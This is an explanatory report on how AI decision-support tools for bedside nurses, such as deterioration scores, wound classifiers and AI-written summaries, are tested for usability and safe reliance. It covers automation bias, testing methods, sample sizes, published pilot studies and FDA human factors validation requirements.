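# Human Factors and Usability Validation of AI Decision-Support Tools for Bedside Nurses

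## What do AI tools do at the bedside, and what is clinical judgement?

A decision-support tool for nurses is software that gives a nurse a score, alert, classification, summary or suggestion about a patient and leaves the decision to a person. Hospitals have used a simple forerunner, the early warning score, since the late 1990s. A nurse measures pulse, breathing, blood pressure and a few other signs, gives each one points based on how far it is from normal, and adds up the points. Many newer tools replace the fixed points with statistical models fitted to large sets of past patient records, and some write text. Human factors is the discipline of studying how people work with equipment, tasks and surroundings, and designing these to suit them. It includes usability validation, which means testing whether the nurses who will use a finished tool can do so safely under realistic conditions.

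AI tools are no longer rare in nursing, though estimates of their use are rough. The market-research firm Black Book Research polled 202 nurses in August 2026 and found that 66% used predictive risk alerts, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. *Nurses’ daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, 2026) reports that 32% of nurses use AI every day, mainly for patient education, communication and administration. Part of the gap is probably due to the wording of the questions, since a nurse can get risk alerts through the patient record without thinking of herself as someone who uses AI.

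### A night shift with five patients

CCBC's *Tenets of Prioritization*, a chapter of an American college textbook, uses an imagined handover of four medical-surgical patients to teach students to set priorities. The following case is also imagined and has the same structure.

A nurse starts her shift at seven in the evening and takes over five surgical patients. A screen shows each patient's deterioration score, which is updated from their record and estimates their risk of an emergency such as cardiac arrest or transfer to intensive care. Under the hospital's protocol, she must call for help when a score passes a threshold. The scores are correctly low for the patients in beds 1 and 3, and correctly high for the man in bed 4, who is losing blood. The man in bed 2 had bowel surgery three days ago. His score is low, but he looks grey, cannot settle and has more pain than he reported at handover.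 He is in the early hours of a serious infection that his recorded vital signs do not yet show. The woman in bed 5 has a chronic lung disease. Her score has passed the threshold because her oxygen level is low, but it is low every night at home, and she is sitting up reading a magazine.

The nurse will not get to consider these five people one at a time without interruption. In *Operational Failures and Interruptions in Hospital Nursing*, Tucker and Spear describe care that moves back and forth among assessment, planning, treatment and evaluation rather than following them in order. Nurses also coordinate other people's work, making sure that blood tests, X-rays and physiotherapy happen.

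Bedside nurses get much of their information second-hand. *Critical Points of Risk in Registered Nurses' Use of a National Early Warning Score* (Nadaf, Bench and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 16 ward nurses at a London hospital about NEWS, the points score that British hospitals share. Healthcare assistants, who are not registered nurses, took most of the vital signs there. One nurse described a round of ten patients that lasts an hour, after which the assistant reports all the results together, so an abnormal score can be in the record for an hour before the registered nurse hears of it. The nurses also complained repeatedly that colleagues write down a breathing rate without counting it, an error that a model relying on the recorded rate cannot correct.

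A ward nurse can examine the patient, start oxygen and give medicines that a doctor has prescribed, but usually cannot order a scan or change the treatment. Nurses therefore often have to ask someone else to act, and that person may be looking at the same score. At the London hospital, policy called for escalation at a score of five, usually to a senior nurse and then to the critical care outreach team, specialists who come to the ward. One nurse told Nadaf and colleagues that many patients had been plainly unwell with a score of zero, and that doctors had replied that the score was zero.

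### What the tools put in front of the nurse

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, leaves fixed scales out of its inventory of hospital AI. Its examples are the Modified Early Warning Score and the Braden scale, which nurses use to rate the risk of pressure injury. Experts set the points on these scales, rather than a model learning them from data. The exclusion is sensible for an inventory of AI, but at the bedside both kinds of score give the nurse a number and a rule for acting on it. Studies of how nurses use fixed scores are therefore relevant to learned scores too. However, a nurse can add up a fixed score by hand and see, for example, that breathing rate accounts for most of it, which she usually cannot do with a learned model.

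Deterioration scores are the most familiar kind. Sepsis scores are similar but cover a single condition, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection. When either score rises, the hospital expects the nurse to go to the patient, repeat the vital signs, look for a cause and, if the score is above the threshold, call for help. Some software also specifies the response. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies Supporting Nurses' Clinical Decision‐Making* (Mikkonen, Tuunainen and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, describes a program on a Canadian medical ward into which staff typed the patient's data. A green message meant the patient was stable. A yellow message meant a mild to moderate abnormality and came with an instruction to order a first level of investigations. A red message added a second level and an urgent call to senior medical staff.

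Fall-risk and pressure-injury tools estimate a patient's chance of falling, or of skin breaking down where it bears weight. The nurse can largely act on these estimates herself, by lowering the bed, helping the patient to the toilet, or turning him every few hours. Some of these tools work in real time. Wells and Park open with Susan, a fictional nurse based on the experiences of real nurses. As she steps in to check on one patient, an alert from a remote nurse sends her to another who is at risk of falling. She has to respond immediately, whereas a score in a list could wait until she had finished with the first patient.

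A wound-image classifier labels a photograph of a wound, for instance with the stage of a pressure injury, and sometimes measures the wound's area. The nurse compares the label with the wound, which she can also smell, touch and ask the patient about. Then she records a stage and chooses a dressing or calls a wound specialist. A wrong label can last a long time because the next nurse reads it in the record as a finding.

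AI-written summaries condense the record for a handover or a shift note, and the hospital expects the nurse to check them against what she knows and correct them. Susan spends part of her night looking for errors in charting summaries and AI-generated orders. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports a union survey in which significant portions of the nurses disagreed with the content of AI-generated risk assessments and handovers. Both accounts come through National Nurses United, a union that campaigns against the way hospitals have brought in AI. Susan's experiences were supplied by its members, 16 nurses in focus groups and about 60 at a workshop, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026). The accounts are enough to establish that nurses now do this correcting work, but they don't show how common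 the errors are, as Wells and Park concede.

Chat assistants give free-text answers to typed questions, such as how to explain a low-salt diet or what a laboratory value might mean. The answer usually doesn't trigger a protocol. The nurse has to decide whether it is right, whether it applies to this patient, and whether to ask a pharmacist instead.

### Clinical judgement in four steps

All these tools feed into the clinical judgement that nurses already exercise. Clinical judgement is what a nurse concludes about a patient's condition and needs, together with the decision to act, wait or call for help. In *Extending Tanner’s framework*, Haanes (2026) distinguishes it from clinical reasoning, the analysing and weighing that lead to it. In *Thinking Like a Nurse*, Tanner (2006) reviewed nearly 200 studies and built from them what is now the standard model, which has four steps: noticing, interpreting,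 responding and reflecting. Many nurses learned this model in school. A presentation for NCSBN, the council of US nursing regulators, reported that 65% of the schools sampled taught with it.

Yakima Valley College's *Tanner’s Clinical Judgment Model* describes noticing as "a perceptual grasp of the situation at hand". The night nurse notices that the man in bed 2 has gone grey and stopped talking. What she notices depends on what she already knows. *Clinical judgement processes of midwives engaged in in-hospital midwife-led births* lists knowledge of the patient's usual responses, knowledge from earlier patients and knowledge from textbooks. Beginners have less of the first two, and earlier research summarised in *Effectiveness of a Simulation-Based Education Program to Improve Novice Nurses' Clinical Judgment* found that they pick up fewer cues than experienced nurses.

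Interpreting means making enough sense of the signs to respond. In bed 2, the nurse needs to judge whether the man's pain relief is wearing off or the join in his bowel has begun to leak. In *A Research-Based Model of Clinical Reasoning*, Tanner distinguishes three ways of doing this. A nurse may reason analytically, by testing one possible cause against another; intuitively, perhaps by recognising a pattern she has seen before; or through narrative, by placing tonight's change in the story of his recovery so far.

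Responding means choosing a course of action, which can include doing nothing. Here the nurse repeats the patient's vital signs, examines his abdomen and rings the surgeon. Reflecting happens partly at the time, as she watches whether he improves, and partly afterwards. Tanner found that a breakdown in judgement often prompts reflection, and that nurses need to reflect to get better at their work.

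On a real ward the steps overlap. The obstetric nurses in *Uncovering the tacit* often noticed, interpreted and responded all at once, under time pressure and with some anxiety. The model is still useful here because it shows where a tool can be used and what is left for the nurse to do.

| Tool | Step at which it enters | What it supplies | What remains for the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration or sepsis score | Noticing; also responding, where a protocol follows | A signal that a patient may be getting worse | See the patient and find the cause |
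| Fall or pressure-injury risk | Noticing; also responding, where prevention follows | A ranking of who needs prevention | Fit the measures to the person |
| Wound-image classifier | Interpreting | A name for what she has already seen | Judge whether the name fits the whole wound |
| AI-written summary | Noticing, often before she meets the patient | Somebody's history, already selected | Find what the selection left out |
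| Chat assistant | Interpreting or responding, when she asks | An explanation or a suggestion | Decide whether it applies to this patient |

The Canadian program's coloured messages cover noticing, interpreting and responding in a single line of text, which leaves the nurse little to do except agree. A plain deterioration score does less. When Nadaf and colleagues mapped NEWS onto the four steps, they put it under noticing, beside the soft signs a nurse observes and the changes the patient reports.

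Tanner's review does not support relying on nurses' judgement alone. Its first conclusion is that what nurses bring to a situation influences their judgements more than the objective data do. What they bring may be ten years of surgical nursing or a fixed idea that this patient complains a lot. Hospitals adopted early warning scores because clinical judgement alone had missed too many deteriorating patients, but the scores have not eliminated missed deterioration.

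### Relying on a machine

The terms for what goes wrong when people use automated aids predate hospital AI, and many of them come from aviation. In *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids* (1996), Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias, in which people use an automated cue as a shortcut instead of searching for information and weighing it themselves. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), distinguished three failures. Operators misuse automation when they rely on it too much and disuse it when they neglect it, while designers and managers abuse it when they automate a function without regard for the people who must work with the result. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See argued that designers should aim for appropriate reliance, with trust that matches what the automation can do.

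Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output too much weight relative to other evidence. If the nurse walks past bed 2 because the patient's score is low, she makes an error of omission, missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. If she calls the outreach team to the woman with the magazine because the score is high, she makes an error of commission, following wrong advice. Both errors are over-reliance, which means accepting the output when it is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting the output when it is right, as she would if she dismissed the high score in bed 4. A decision not to follow an alert or recommendation is called an override, and it can be a good decision or a dangerous one. Appropriate reliance means judging each case separately, accepting correct output and rejecting wrong output, which on this night means accepting three scores and overruling two.

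A nurse's action alone does not show her reasons. She may call about bed 5 because she believes the AI tool's number or because the protocol requires her to call, and only the first is automation bias. She also cannot tell whether the tool's output is right by looking at the output alone. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* (Alqaisi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) proposes a bedside memory aid that has the nurse ask of an alert, "does this output align with my clinical assessment?" This is a good question if she has made an assessment. The aid is still a proposal. The 31 professionals who rated its relevance gave it an average of 0.78, below the 0.90 threshold its developers had set.

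### Accurate, usable, helpful

People who buy, build and study these tools often fail to distinguish whether the algorithm is accurate, whether nurses can operate the tool, and whether nurses make better decisions with it. Showing one of these does not establish either of the others.

Accuracy concerns the algorithm and the patients, and researchers can measure it without a nurse present. In an invented example, the night nurse works 200 shifts with five patients each, or 1,000 patient-nights, and a patient deteriorates on 20 of them. The tool flags 16 of those 20 and 49 of the other 980. This is respectable performance, since the tool detects 80% of the deteriorations and raises no alert on 95% of the uneventful nights. But only 16 of its 65 alerts are true, which gives a positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are true) of about 25%.

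A tool's usability is how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular users, here bedside nurses, can reach their goals with it in the place where they use it. The typical usability failure is a use error, an action or failure to act by the user that leads to a result the maker did not intend and the user did not expect. For example, a nurse might mean to silence one patient's alert but silence the alerts for all five patients. This can happen even if the algorithm is accurate.

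The last question is joint performance, or how well nurse and tool decide together. Suppose that without the tool the nurse would recognise 15 of the 20 deteriorations, including three of the four that the tool misses. If she acts on every true alert and keeps checking her patients as before, together they catch 19. If she stops checking patients because their scores are low, they catch 16. If false alarms also lead her to dismiss a quarter of the true alerts, they catch 12, fewer than she would have caught alone. The algorithm is the same in all three cases, and she may operate the screen without error in each.

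Little published research addresses this last question. Alqaisi and colleagues cite a review of 93 studies of AI in nursing, only 7% of which had tested the technology in real clinical settings. Mikkonen and colleagues searched for experiments on AI and nurses' decisions from 2005 to 2024. They screened 3,610 records and kept eight studies, which on average met 31% of the criteria on a standard quality checklist. In one of the eight, researchers gave eleven nurses an algorithm for assessing seizures by telephone and measured how confident the nurses felt about guiding care decisions, so the study doesn't show whether their decisions improved.

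## How is a bedside AI tool tested for usability?

To check whether nurses can operate a tool, design teams use methods that are older than hospital AI. Most of these tests are formative, meaning that teams run them during design to find and fix problems while changes are still easy to make. A team usually starts by watching nurses at work, then has experts inspect the screens, asks a few nurses to think aloud while using a prototype, and finally has nurses use the tool in simulated ward work. Regulators also require a final test for some products. Teams often skip steps. Cho, Keenan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Usability of a Clinical Decision Support System*, note that many decision-support systems reach the ward without rigorous usability testing. None of the studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* had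 carried out a structured usability evaluation.

### From the ward to a simulated shift

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, calls the first step contextual inquiry in its 2016 guidance. Observers watch people use an existing device where they normally use it, and ask them what they are doing and why. For a new deterioration score, they would follow nurses who use the current early warning score. This reveals facts about the work that designers in an office would not think to ask about. For example, a London nurse told Nadaf and colleagues about an hour-long delay in hearing of abnormal scores. A clearer display would not shorten that delay unless it reached the registered nurse directly.

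The team then writes a task analysis, which lists each step in using the tool and the errors possible at each. The FDA's example is a hand-held blood glucose meter, which has seven steps, from inserting the test strip to deciding what to do about the reading. For a deterioration score, the nurse might have to notice that the score has changed, find the patient on the screen, read the score and the time of its last update, look at the trend, compare all this with the patient's condition, and decide what to do. The analyst asks what the nurse has to perceive, work out and physically do at each step, how that could fail, and what harm would follow. For example, the nurse could mistake a 25-minute-old score for the current one. Steps at which an error could cause serious harm are called critical tasks, and later tests have to include them. Task analysis can cover rare errors that would not come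 up by chance in a small test, but only if the analyst thinks of them.

Next, experts inspect the screens against a list of design principles, or heuristics. Cho and colleagues used the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen's ten heuristics, which include letting users undo their actions and preventing errors. Their six experts, four of them from nursing, examined a care-planning program that gives nurses suggestions for palliative care. Each expert worked through two patient cases alone and rated the violations from 0 (no problem) to 4 (usability catastrophe). User control and error prevention had the worst mean severity, at 2.00 each. Nurses could not go back and change a rating they had entered for a patient's condition, which the experts from outside nursing in particular considered a major problem. The nursing experts repeatedly raised the pain scale, because a 1 meant severe pain in this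 program but usually means mild pain on ward scales. The heuristic this violated had a mean severity of only 1.00, yet a nurse who misreads the scale may leave severe pain untreated.

Nurses had already repeatedly tested an earlier desktop version of the same program. Expert inspection can still find problems at that stage, partly because experts deliberately try things that users seldom do in a short session, such as reversing an entry. It also requires fewer people. Cho and colleagues cite estimates that three experts find 80% to 90% of usability problems, while finding 95% takes at least twenty users. But an informatics expert working without interruptions cannot show how often ward nurses would make a given error or how they would interpret the screen.

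In a think-aloud session, a nurse works through a task on a prototype and says what she is thinking. In *Adapting a digital quality improvement system (Neotree) for newborn care*, six nurses in Malawi did this with an app for assessing sick babies. Three took part in both rounds of testing and three in only the second. Each clinical scenario took about half an hour, and the researchers used prompts such as "what is causing you to pause". They also asked whether the clinical content suited the nurse's own facility, which an outside expert could not have answered.

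Thinking aloud during a test changes what people do. The FDA accepts it during design but not in the final validation test, because it does not reflect how people use a device. This matters more for AI tools than for most equipment, because a nurse who has to explain why she believes a score is made to consider whether she should believe it. A think-aloud session will therefore probably understate automation bias.

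In a simulated shift, nurses use the tool on mannequins or scripted records while the test team changes the patients' condition and interrupts the nurses. The FDA advises including whatever could affect real use, such as dim lighting, several alarms at once, distractions and competing tasks. For the night nurse with five patients, the phone might ring while she is silencing the alert for bed 5, and the score for bed 4 might pass the threshold while she is helping the patient in bed 1 to the toilet. Simulation reveals slips that depend on memory and workload. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a user leaves some fields of a patient's data blank after an interruption and doesn't know it, so she could not have reported the error while thinking aloud.

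Published simulations are often calmer than that. In *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction*, Oh, Kim and Jang (2026) arranged a room like the nurses' station of an intensive care unit (ICU) and had one nurse at a time work through 18 tasks in 20 minutes. They describe no interruptions. Recruiting is also difficult because practising nurses have little time to visit a laboratory. In *Bringing usability testing to the front lines*, Nyarko, Lee and colleagues (2026) took their simulation to a national conference of critical care nurses instead. They were testing infusion pumps, but the approach would work equally well for a risk display.

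Even a demanding simulation has limits. The FDA warns that participants may be "unrealistically well trained, capable, or careful" during the test. A session of an hour or two also cannot reproduce alert fatigue, in which nurses respond less to alerts after weeks of ones that needed no action.

### What testers record

The simplest measure is task completion. Observers usually classify each attempt as completed, completed with issues, or not completed. Oh and colleagues counted tasks completed with issues as successes, which is common practice, but those issues can include near misses, which the FDA calls close calls. In a close call, the user makes an error or has a difficulty that could have led to harm, but recovers in time. Observers need to record close calls separately and ask the nurse about them afterwards. Interviews can't replace observation because, as the FDA notes, a user may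 make several errors without noticing any and have no complaints.

Task time is easy to measure but can be misleading. The FDA regards it as a measure of successful performance only where speed matters clinically, as with a defibrillator. With an AI tool, a fast time is also ambiguous because the quickest way to deal with a suggested label is to accept it without looking at the wound.

Eye tracking records where a user looks and for how long. *User Experience Study of the Patient Monitoring Systems* (Choi and Jang, 2024) used it with 22 ICU nurses and conventional patient monitors. Choi and Jang were concerned about reports from other countries of patients who got worse after staff failed to recognise an alarm. The method also works during real care. In *Visual attention during post-handover bedside observation of critically ill patients*, 66 Japanese critical care nurses wore eye-tracking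 glasses during routine observation after handover. For a risk score, eye tracking could show whether a nurse looked at the vital signs before acting on the score, but not how the nurse interpreted them.

The System Usability Scale (SUS) is a questionnaire that users fill in after trying a product. John Brooke wrote it in 1986, and according to UXPA's *SUStisfied?*, a magazine article from an association of usability professionals, it is the most used questionnaire on perceived usability. It has ten statements, which users answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones unfavourable, so the scoring reverses the latter:

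SUS = 2.5 × [sum over odd items of (answer − 1) + sum over even items of (5 − answer)]

Suppose the night nurse fills it in for her deterioration score.

| Statement, shortened | Her answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it often | 4 | 3 |
| 2. It is needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4. I would need technical help | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 4 | 3 |
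| 6. It is too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 4 |
| 8. It is cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 4 | 3 |
| 10. I had a lot to learn first | 2 | 3 |

Her points add up to 32, and 32 × 2.5 gives a score of 80. Scores run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages. Oh and colleagues use a common set of labels for score ranges, in which 50.9 to 71.3 is "OK" and 71.4 to 85.4 is "Good". Brooke's original paper reported no test of the scale's reliability or validity, according to the HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of research questionnaires.

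The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures how demanding people found a task. It came from aviation and has six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, users also weight the ratings by importance, but researchers often leave out the weights. If a nurse's ratings out of 100 were 70, 30, 65, 25, 60 and 50, her unweighted average would be 50. According to *How to Conduct Usability Testing of Medical Education Simulations*, the index has no formal cut points. *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* cites a meta-analysis in which the middle half of scores in medical studies lay between 39 and 61, so 50 is an ordinary score. If workload falls after an AI tool is introduced, the tool could have taken over tedious work, or nurses could have stopped checking, and the index does not distinguish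 between the two.

### How many nurses does a test need?

Suppose a problem affects a share p of users. One participant avoids it with probability 1 − p, and all n participants avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the problem at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share of users affected | 5 users | 15 users | 50 users | 150 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.76 | 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
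| 10% | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 2% | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 0.5% | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The top row shows why formative tests are small. Outsourced Pharma (2019), a trade publication, reports that IEC 62366-2, the international guidance on usability engineering for medical devices, suggests five to eight participants based on this formula. Several small rounds are more useful than one large one if the team fixes the problems it finds after each round.

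Final tests commonly include at least 15 people from each user group. To support this minimum, the FDA cites a 2003 experiment in which Laura Faulkner had 60 people use one piece of software and then drew repeated samples from the results. Samples of five people found 86% of the known problems on average, but the worst sample found only 55%. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and 90% at worst. The known problems were only those that showed up among the 60 people, so they probably didn't include an error that one user in a thousand makes.

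The FDA itself says that the formula's assumptions do not hold in reality. Users differ in how likely they are to meet a problem, meeting one problem can make another more or less likely, and nobody knows p in advance. *How many testers are needed to assure the usability of medical devices?* (Borsci, Macredie and colleagues, 2014) concludes that no sample size fixed beforehand can guarantee a reliable assessment. The formula is still a useful warning that the chance of detecting a problem depends on how common it is, not on how much harm it does. With 15 nurses, a team will probably see a problem that affects 10% of users, such as a confusing menu, but has only a 26% chance of seeing a fatal mistake that 2% would make. In a hospital with 1,000 nurses, about 20 would make that mistake.

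Fifteen sessions without a particular error do not prove that the error is rare. If 18% of nurses were prone to it, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. Larger samples are more likely to reveal errors but cost more. A presentation published by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, estimated that tests with 45 to 90 people plus thorough questioning have a decent chance of detecting critical use errors, and that studies with the statistical power of a clinical trial would need hundreds or thousands of people. In *The Optimal Sample Size for Usability Testing, From the Manufacturer’s Perspective*, Caron, Vandewalle and colleagues compared the cost of each extra participant in a test of an adrenaline injector with the value of what the manufacturer would learn. They found that recruiting more people stopped being worthwhile only after 90.

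An error may be rare because few nurses would make it or because the situation that provokes it seldom arises. In the second case, testers can find the error more cheaply by creating the situation on purpose. Suppose a deterioration score is badly wrong for one patient in 200, and 40% of nurses would accept it when it is. If every score in the test script is correct, the problem won't appear however many nurses take part. But 15 nurses are almost certain to reveal it if each of them sees one wrong score. Wrong outputs that testers insert to see whether users catch them are called seeded errors. Small tests are still unlikely to reveal rare slips made under ordinary conditions, so for those the team has to rely on task analysis, safeguards in the design, and incident reports once the tool is in use.

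### What tests with nurses have found

A pilot at LMU Hospital in Munich went beyond simulation by testing an AI tool on seven wards. Pinnekamp, Priester and colleagues published the results in January 2026 in *Effects of a transformer-based AI-based application to support incontinence-associated dermatitis*. Their app distinguishes pressure injuries from incontinence-associated dermatitis, a skin inflammation caused by prolonged contact with urine or stool. The two can look alike, especially early on, and staff often confuse them. The nurse photographs the wound, enters the patient's mobility, continence and sensation, and marks the wound's edge. The app then suggests a wound type and a severity category, which the nurse must review and confirm. It withholds a suggestion if the model's confidence is below 80% for the type or 60% for the category.

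The researchers watched 45 nurses treat wounds with the hospital's usual method, a digital camera and a paper ruler. After the app was ready, they watched 43 nurses use it. A member of the study team independently assessed every wound to provide a reference for comparison.

| Measure | Usual method | AI app |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes for care and documentation | 9.2 | 12.8 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 48.8 | 46.9 |
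| Guideline adherence (0 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Nurse named the right wound type | 91% | 88% |
| Right category, where the type was right | 32% | 66% |
| Usability (UMUX-LITE, a short questionnaire) | 65.4 | 71.0 |

The researchers had expected the app to save time, but it added almost four minutes. They attributed this partly to nurses' lack of practice and partly to fuller documentation, though they had not checked how complete the notes were under the usual method. Neither the workload difference nor the usability difference was statistically significant, and the study had very little power to detect a workload difference as small as the one it found.

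It is unclear how much of the pilot's improvement in guideline adherence came from the AI. Part of the gain came from the blanch test, in which the nurse presses reddened skin to see whether it turns pale. The share of nurses who either did the test when it was needed or did not need to do it rose from 62% to 88%. The app prompted nurses for the result, which a paper form could also have done. Nurses with the app were also much better at assigning categories, although the model was poor at this. On F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, the model reached 0.86 for wound type but 0.55 for categories of pressure injury and 0.29 for categories of dermatitis. Pinnekamp and colleagues suggest that the app's written guidance on classification may have helped. In a regression that allowed for other factors, the type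 of ward predicted adherence but using the app did not. The nurses were volunteers, the two phases followed each other without random assignment, and 71 of the 88 observations came from intensive care, so differences in staff or patients may account for some of the results.

Oh and colleagues tested a display that turns ICU patients' vital signs into a cardiac arrest score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 30 minutes. The display's border turns yellow above a score of 40 and red above 70. The 22 nurses in the test had almost 14 years' experience on average and received 15 minutes of training. They completed 90% of tasks, and all of them could find the score. But only 10 could set the limits at which the score raises an alarm, because the button was hard to see, and only 12 found the record of earlier scores.

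Six nurses also failed to confirm how severe an alarm was, which was one of the three critical tasks. Their previous system had used red, yellow and cyan for the three levels, while the new one used red, flashing yellow and steady yellow. The success rate still met the researchers' goal of at least 70%, but that goal is low for a task they had classed as critical. They had not classed setting the limits as critical, though a nurse who sets the upper limit at 90 by mistake will get no red alarm for a patient at 80. Oh and colleagues expect errors to decrease with training and use. The nurses gave the system 4.5 out of 5 for satisfaction, and their mean SUS score was 67.3, in the "OK" band.

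Choi, Kim and Jang (2025), in *Enhancing the Usability of Patient Monitoring Devices in Intensive Care Units*, followed a monitor through several rounds of design. Five ICU staff tried it on a dummy patient, and 72 nurses who had used it on their units answered a survey. The team then renamed some unfamiliar measurements and added an early warning score that used fixed points rather than a learned model. When 23 nurses tested the revised version, task success rose from 86% to 90%, and satisfaction rose from 75 to 90 out of 100. The improvement is less certain than it looks because different people took the two tests, the later one had additional tasks, and the satisfaction scale went from seven points to five.

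Other tests of risk displays have been smaller. In *Usability and Workflow Integration of a Machine Learning–Derived Neonatal Risk Predictor*, about ten frontline health workers in Kenyan newborn units rated a tool. Six of the eight who answered said they would use it frequently, and five of nine felt confident using it alone. In *Human-Centered Design and Iterative Refinement of Tools and Methods*, seven physicians and nurses in outpatient cancer care gave a risk display an average SUS score of 76. Their comments were more useful than the score. They asked the designers to remove the percentage change in the risk score and did not recognise the term "unplanned treatment event", which the team replaced.

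### Why a high usability score does not show safe use

None of the ten SUS statements covers whether the tool's output was right, or whether the user would have noticed if it was wrong. The night nurse who gave the tool a score of 80 may have accepted all five deterioration scores, including the falsely low one for the man in bed 2. Accepting them all might even have raised her rating, because she would have felt confident (statement 9) and found nothing cumbersome (statement 8). A colleague who examined each patient and overruled two of the scores might well have found the tool more trouble to use. Finding out whether nurses who like a tool are also more willing to accept its mistakes requires experiments.

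Task completion has the same gap when the tasks only test whether nurses can use the screen. All 22 nurses in the Korean test could read the cardiac arrest score, but they would also have passed if the score itself had been wrong. Oh and colleagues leave the score's contribution to clinical decisions to future studies. The Munich researchers compared both the nurses and the model with the reference assessment, but they did not report what nurses did when the model's suggestion was wrong. That would have been the most informative result in the study, because the model was so weak on severity categories.

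Satisfaction surveys measure safe use even less directly. In *Construction and prototype effect evaluation of a multi-agent collaborative system*, 86 operating room nurses gave an AI system an average of 4.32 out of 5 on a questionnaire the researchers designed themselves. One of its five parts measured nurses' confidence that the system improved safety, which could be high even if patients were no safer.

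A short experiment can test whether users catch errors. Biro and Ratwani describe one in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, though it involved physicians rather than nurses. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, including one that missed a possible diabetic emergency. The doctors overlooked about two-thirds of the errors, and only one caught all four.

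## What must a manufacturer prove to regulators, and which tools are exempt?

What a manufacturer must prove about nurses' use of a tool before selling it in the US depends on whether the tool is legally a medical device. If it is, the manufacturer must control the risks that come from its use, and the FDA may ask to see the results of a final test with real users. If it isn't, device law does not apply, even if many nurses rely on the tool.

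### From intended users to the cause of each error

The FDA set out its human factors process for devices in a 2016 guidance, transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics (*2016 FDA Guidance*, 2016). The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may take another route if it satisfies the law. The night nurse's deterioration score can serve as a worked example of the process.

The manufacturer first describes the users, the settings and the user interface. Registered nurses read the score, healthcare assistants enter the vital signs used to calculate it, and the outreach team hears about it by telephone. They work in dim light, with noise and interruptions. The FDA counts the screen, alerts, instructions and training as part of the interface.

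The use-related risk analysis then adds to the task analysis how severe each harm would be and how the manufacturer controls it. The FDA has manufacturers rank use errors by the severity of the harm because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a use error in advance. The recommended table appears in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026), slides by two members of the FDA's human factors team. A shortened version for the deterioration score might look like this.

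| Task | Possible use error | Possible harm | Critical task? | Risk control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the score | Takes an old score for the current one | Late treatment | Yes | Screen withholds a score based on old vital signs | Simulated shift with one overdue set of vital signs |
| Decide what a low score means | Reads it as safe and does not examine the patient | Untreated infection, death | Yes | Nurse can trigger the same call by entering her own concern | Simulated patient who is ill with a low score |
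| Respond to a high score | Puts it off as a probable false alarm | Cardiac arrest without help at hand | Yes | Alert passes to a second nurse after a delay | High score during another urgent task |
| Silence an alert | Silences all five patients | Missed emergency | Yes | Button works for one patient at a time | Two alerts at once |
| Open the trend graph | Cannot find it | A little lost time | No | Clearer label | Observed during the other tasks |

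The second row is the hardest to deal with. If the nurse takes the low score for the man in bed 2 to mean he is safe and walks past, the manufacturer could argue that the algorithm failed and that she used the screen correctly. The FDA counts an action as a use error only if it differs from what the manufacturer expected and the result was not caused by device failure alone. Here device failure is only part of the cause, since a nurse who examined the man might well have caught the problem. The FDA recognises hazards that arise from both device failure and use.

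The treatment of a nurse walking past a patient with a falsely low score depends on what the manufacturer expects nurses to do. If the instructions tell nurses to assess every patient whatever the score, walking past is a use error and belongs in the analysis. If the manufacturer expects nurses to use low scores to decide whom to see last, walking past is part of the intended use. The false low score is then a hazard of the device itself, and the manufacturer must address it as one.

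The FDA ranks risk controls in the order given by ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management. Manufacturers should first try to design the hazard out, then add protective measures such as alerts and interlocks, and rely on warnings and training last, because manuals get lost and people forget what they learned. For the low-score hazard, the designers could remove the word "stable" and the colour green from the screen. They could also add a protective measure by letting a nurse's concern trigger the same call as a high score. A line in the manual telling nurses not to rely on the score alone is the cheapest but weakest control. None of these controls removes the hazard, because every model misses some patients.

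The human factors validation test checks whether the controls work. Participants have to represent the real users and perform every critical task with the final interface, in conditions realistic enough for the results to apply on the ward. The FDA does not allow the manufacturer's own employees to take part, except in rare cases. Participants get the same training as real users would, then wait an hour, a day or longer before the test so that they have time to forget some of it. The instructions are available, but nobody tells them to read them. Participants should live in the US because clinical practice differs elsewhere, so the Korean test of the cardiac arrest score would need a special justification.

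The minimum of 15 participants applies to each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks with the device or if their characteristics would change how they use it. If the manufacturer treats registered nurses, assistants and outreach staff as three groups, it needs at least 45 people.

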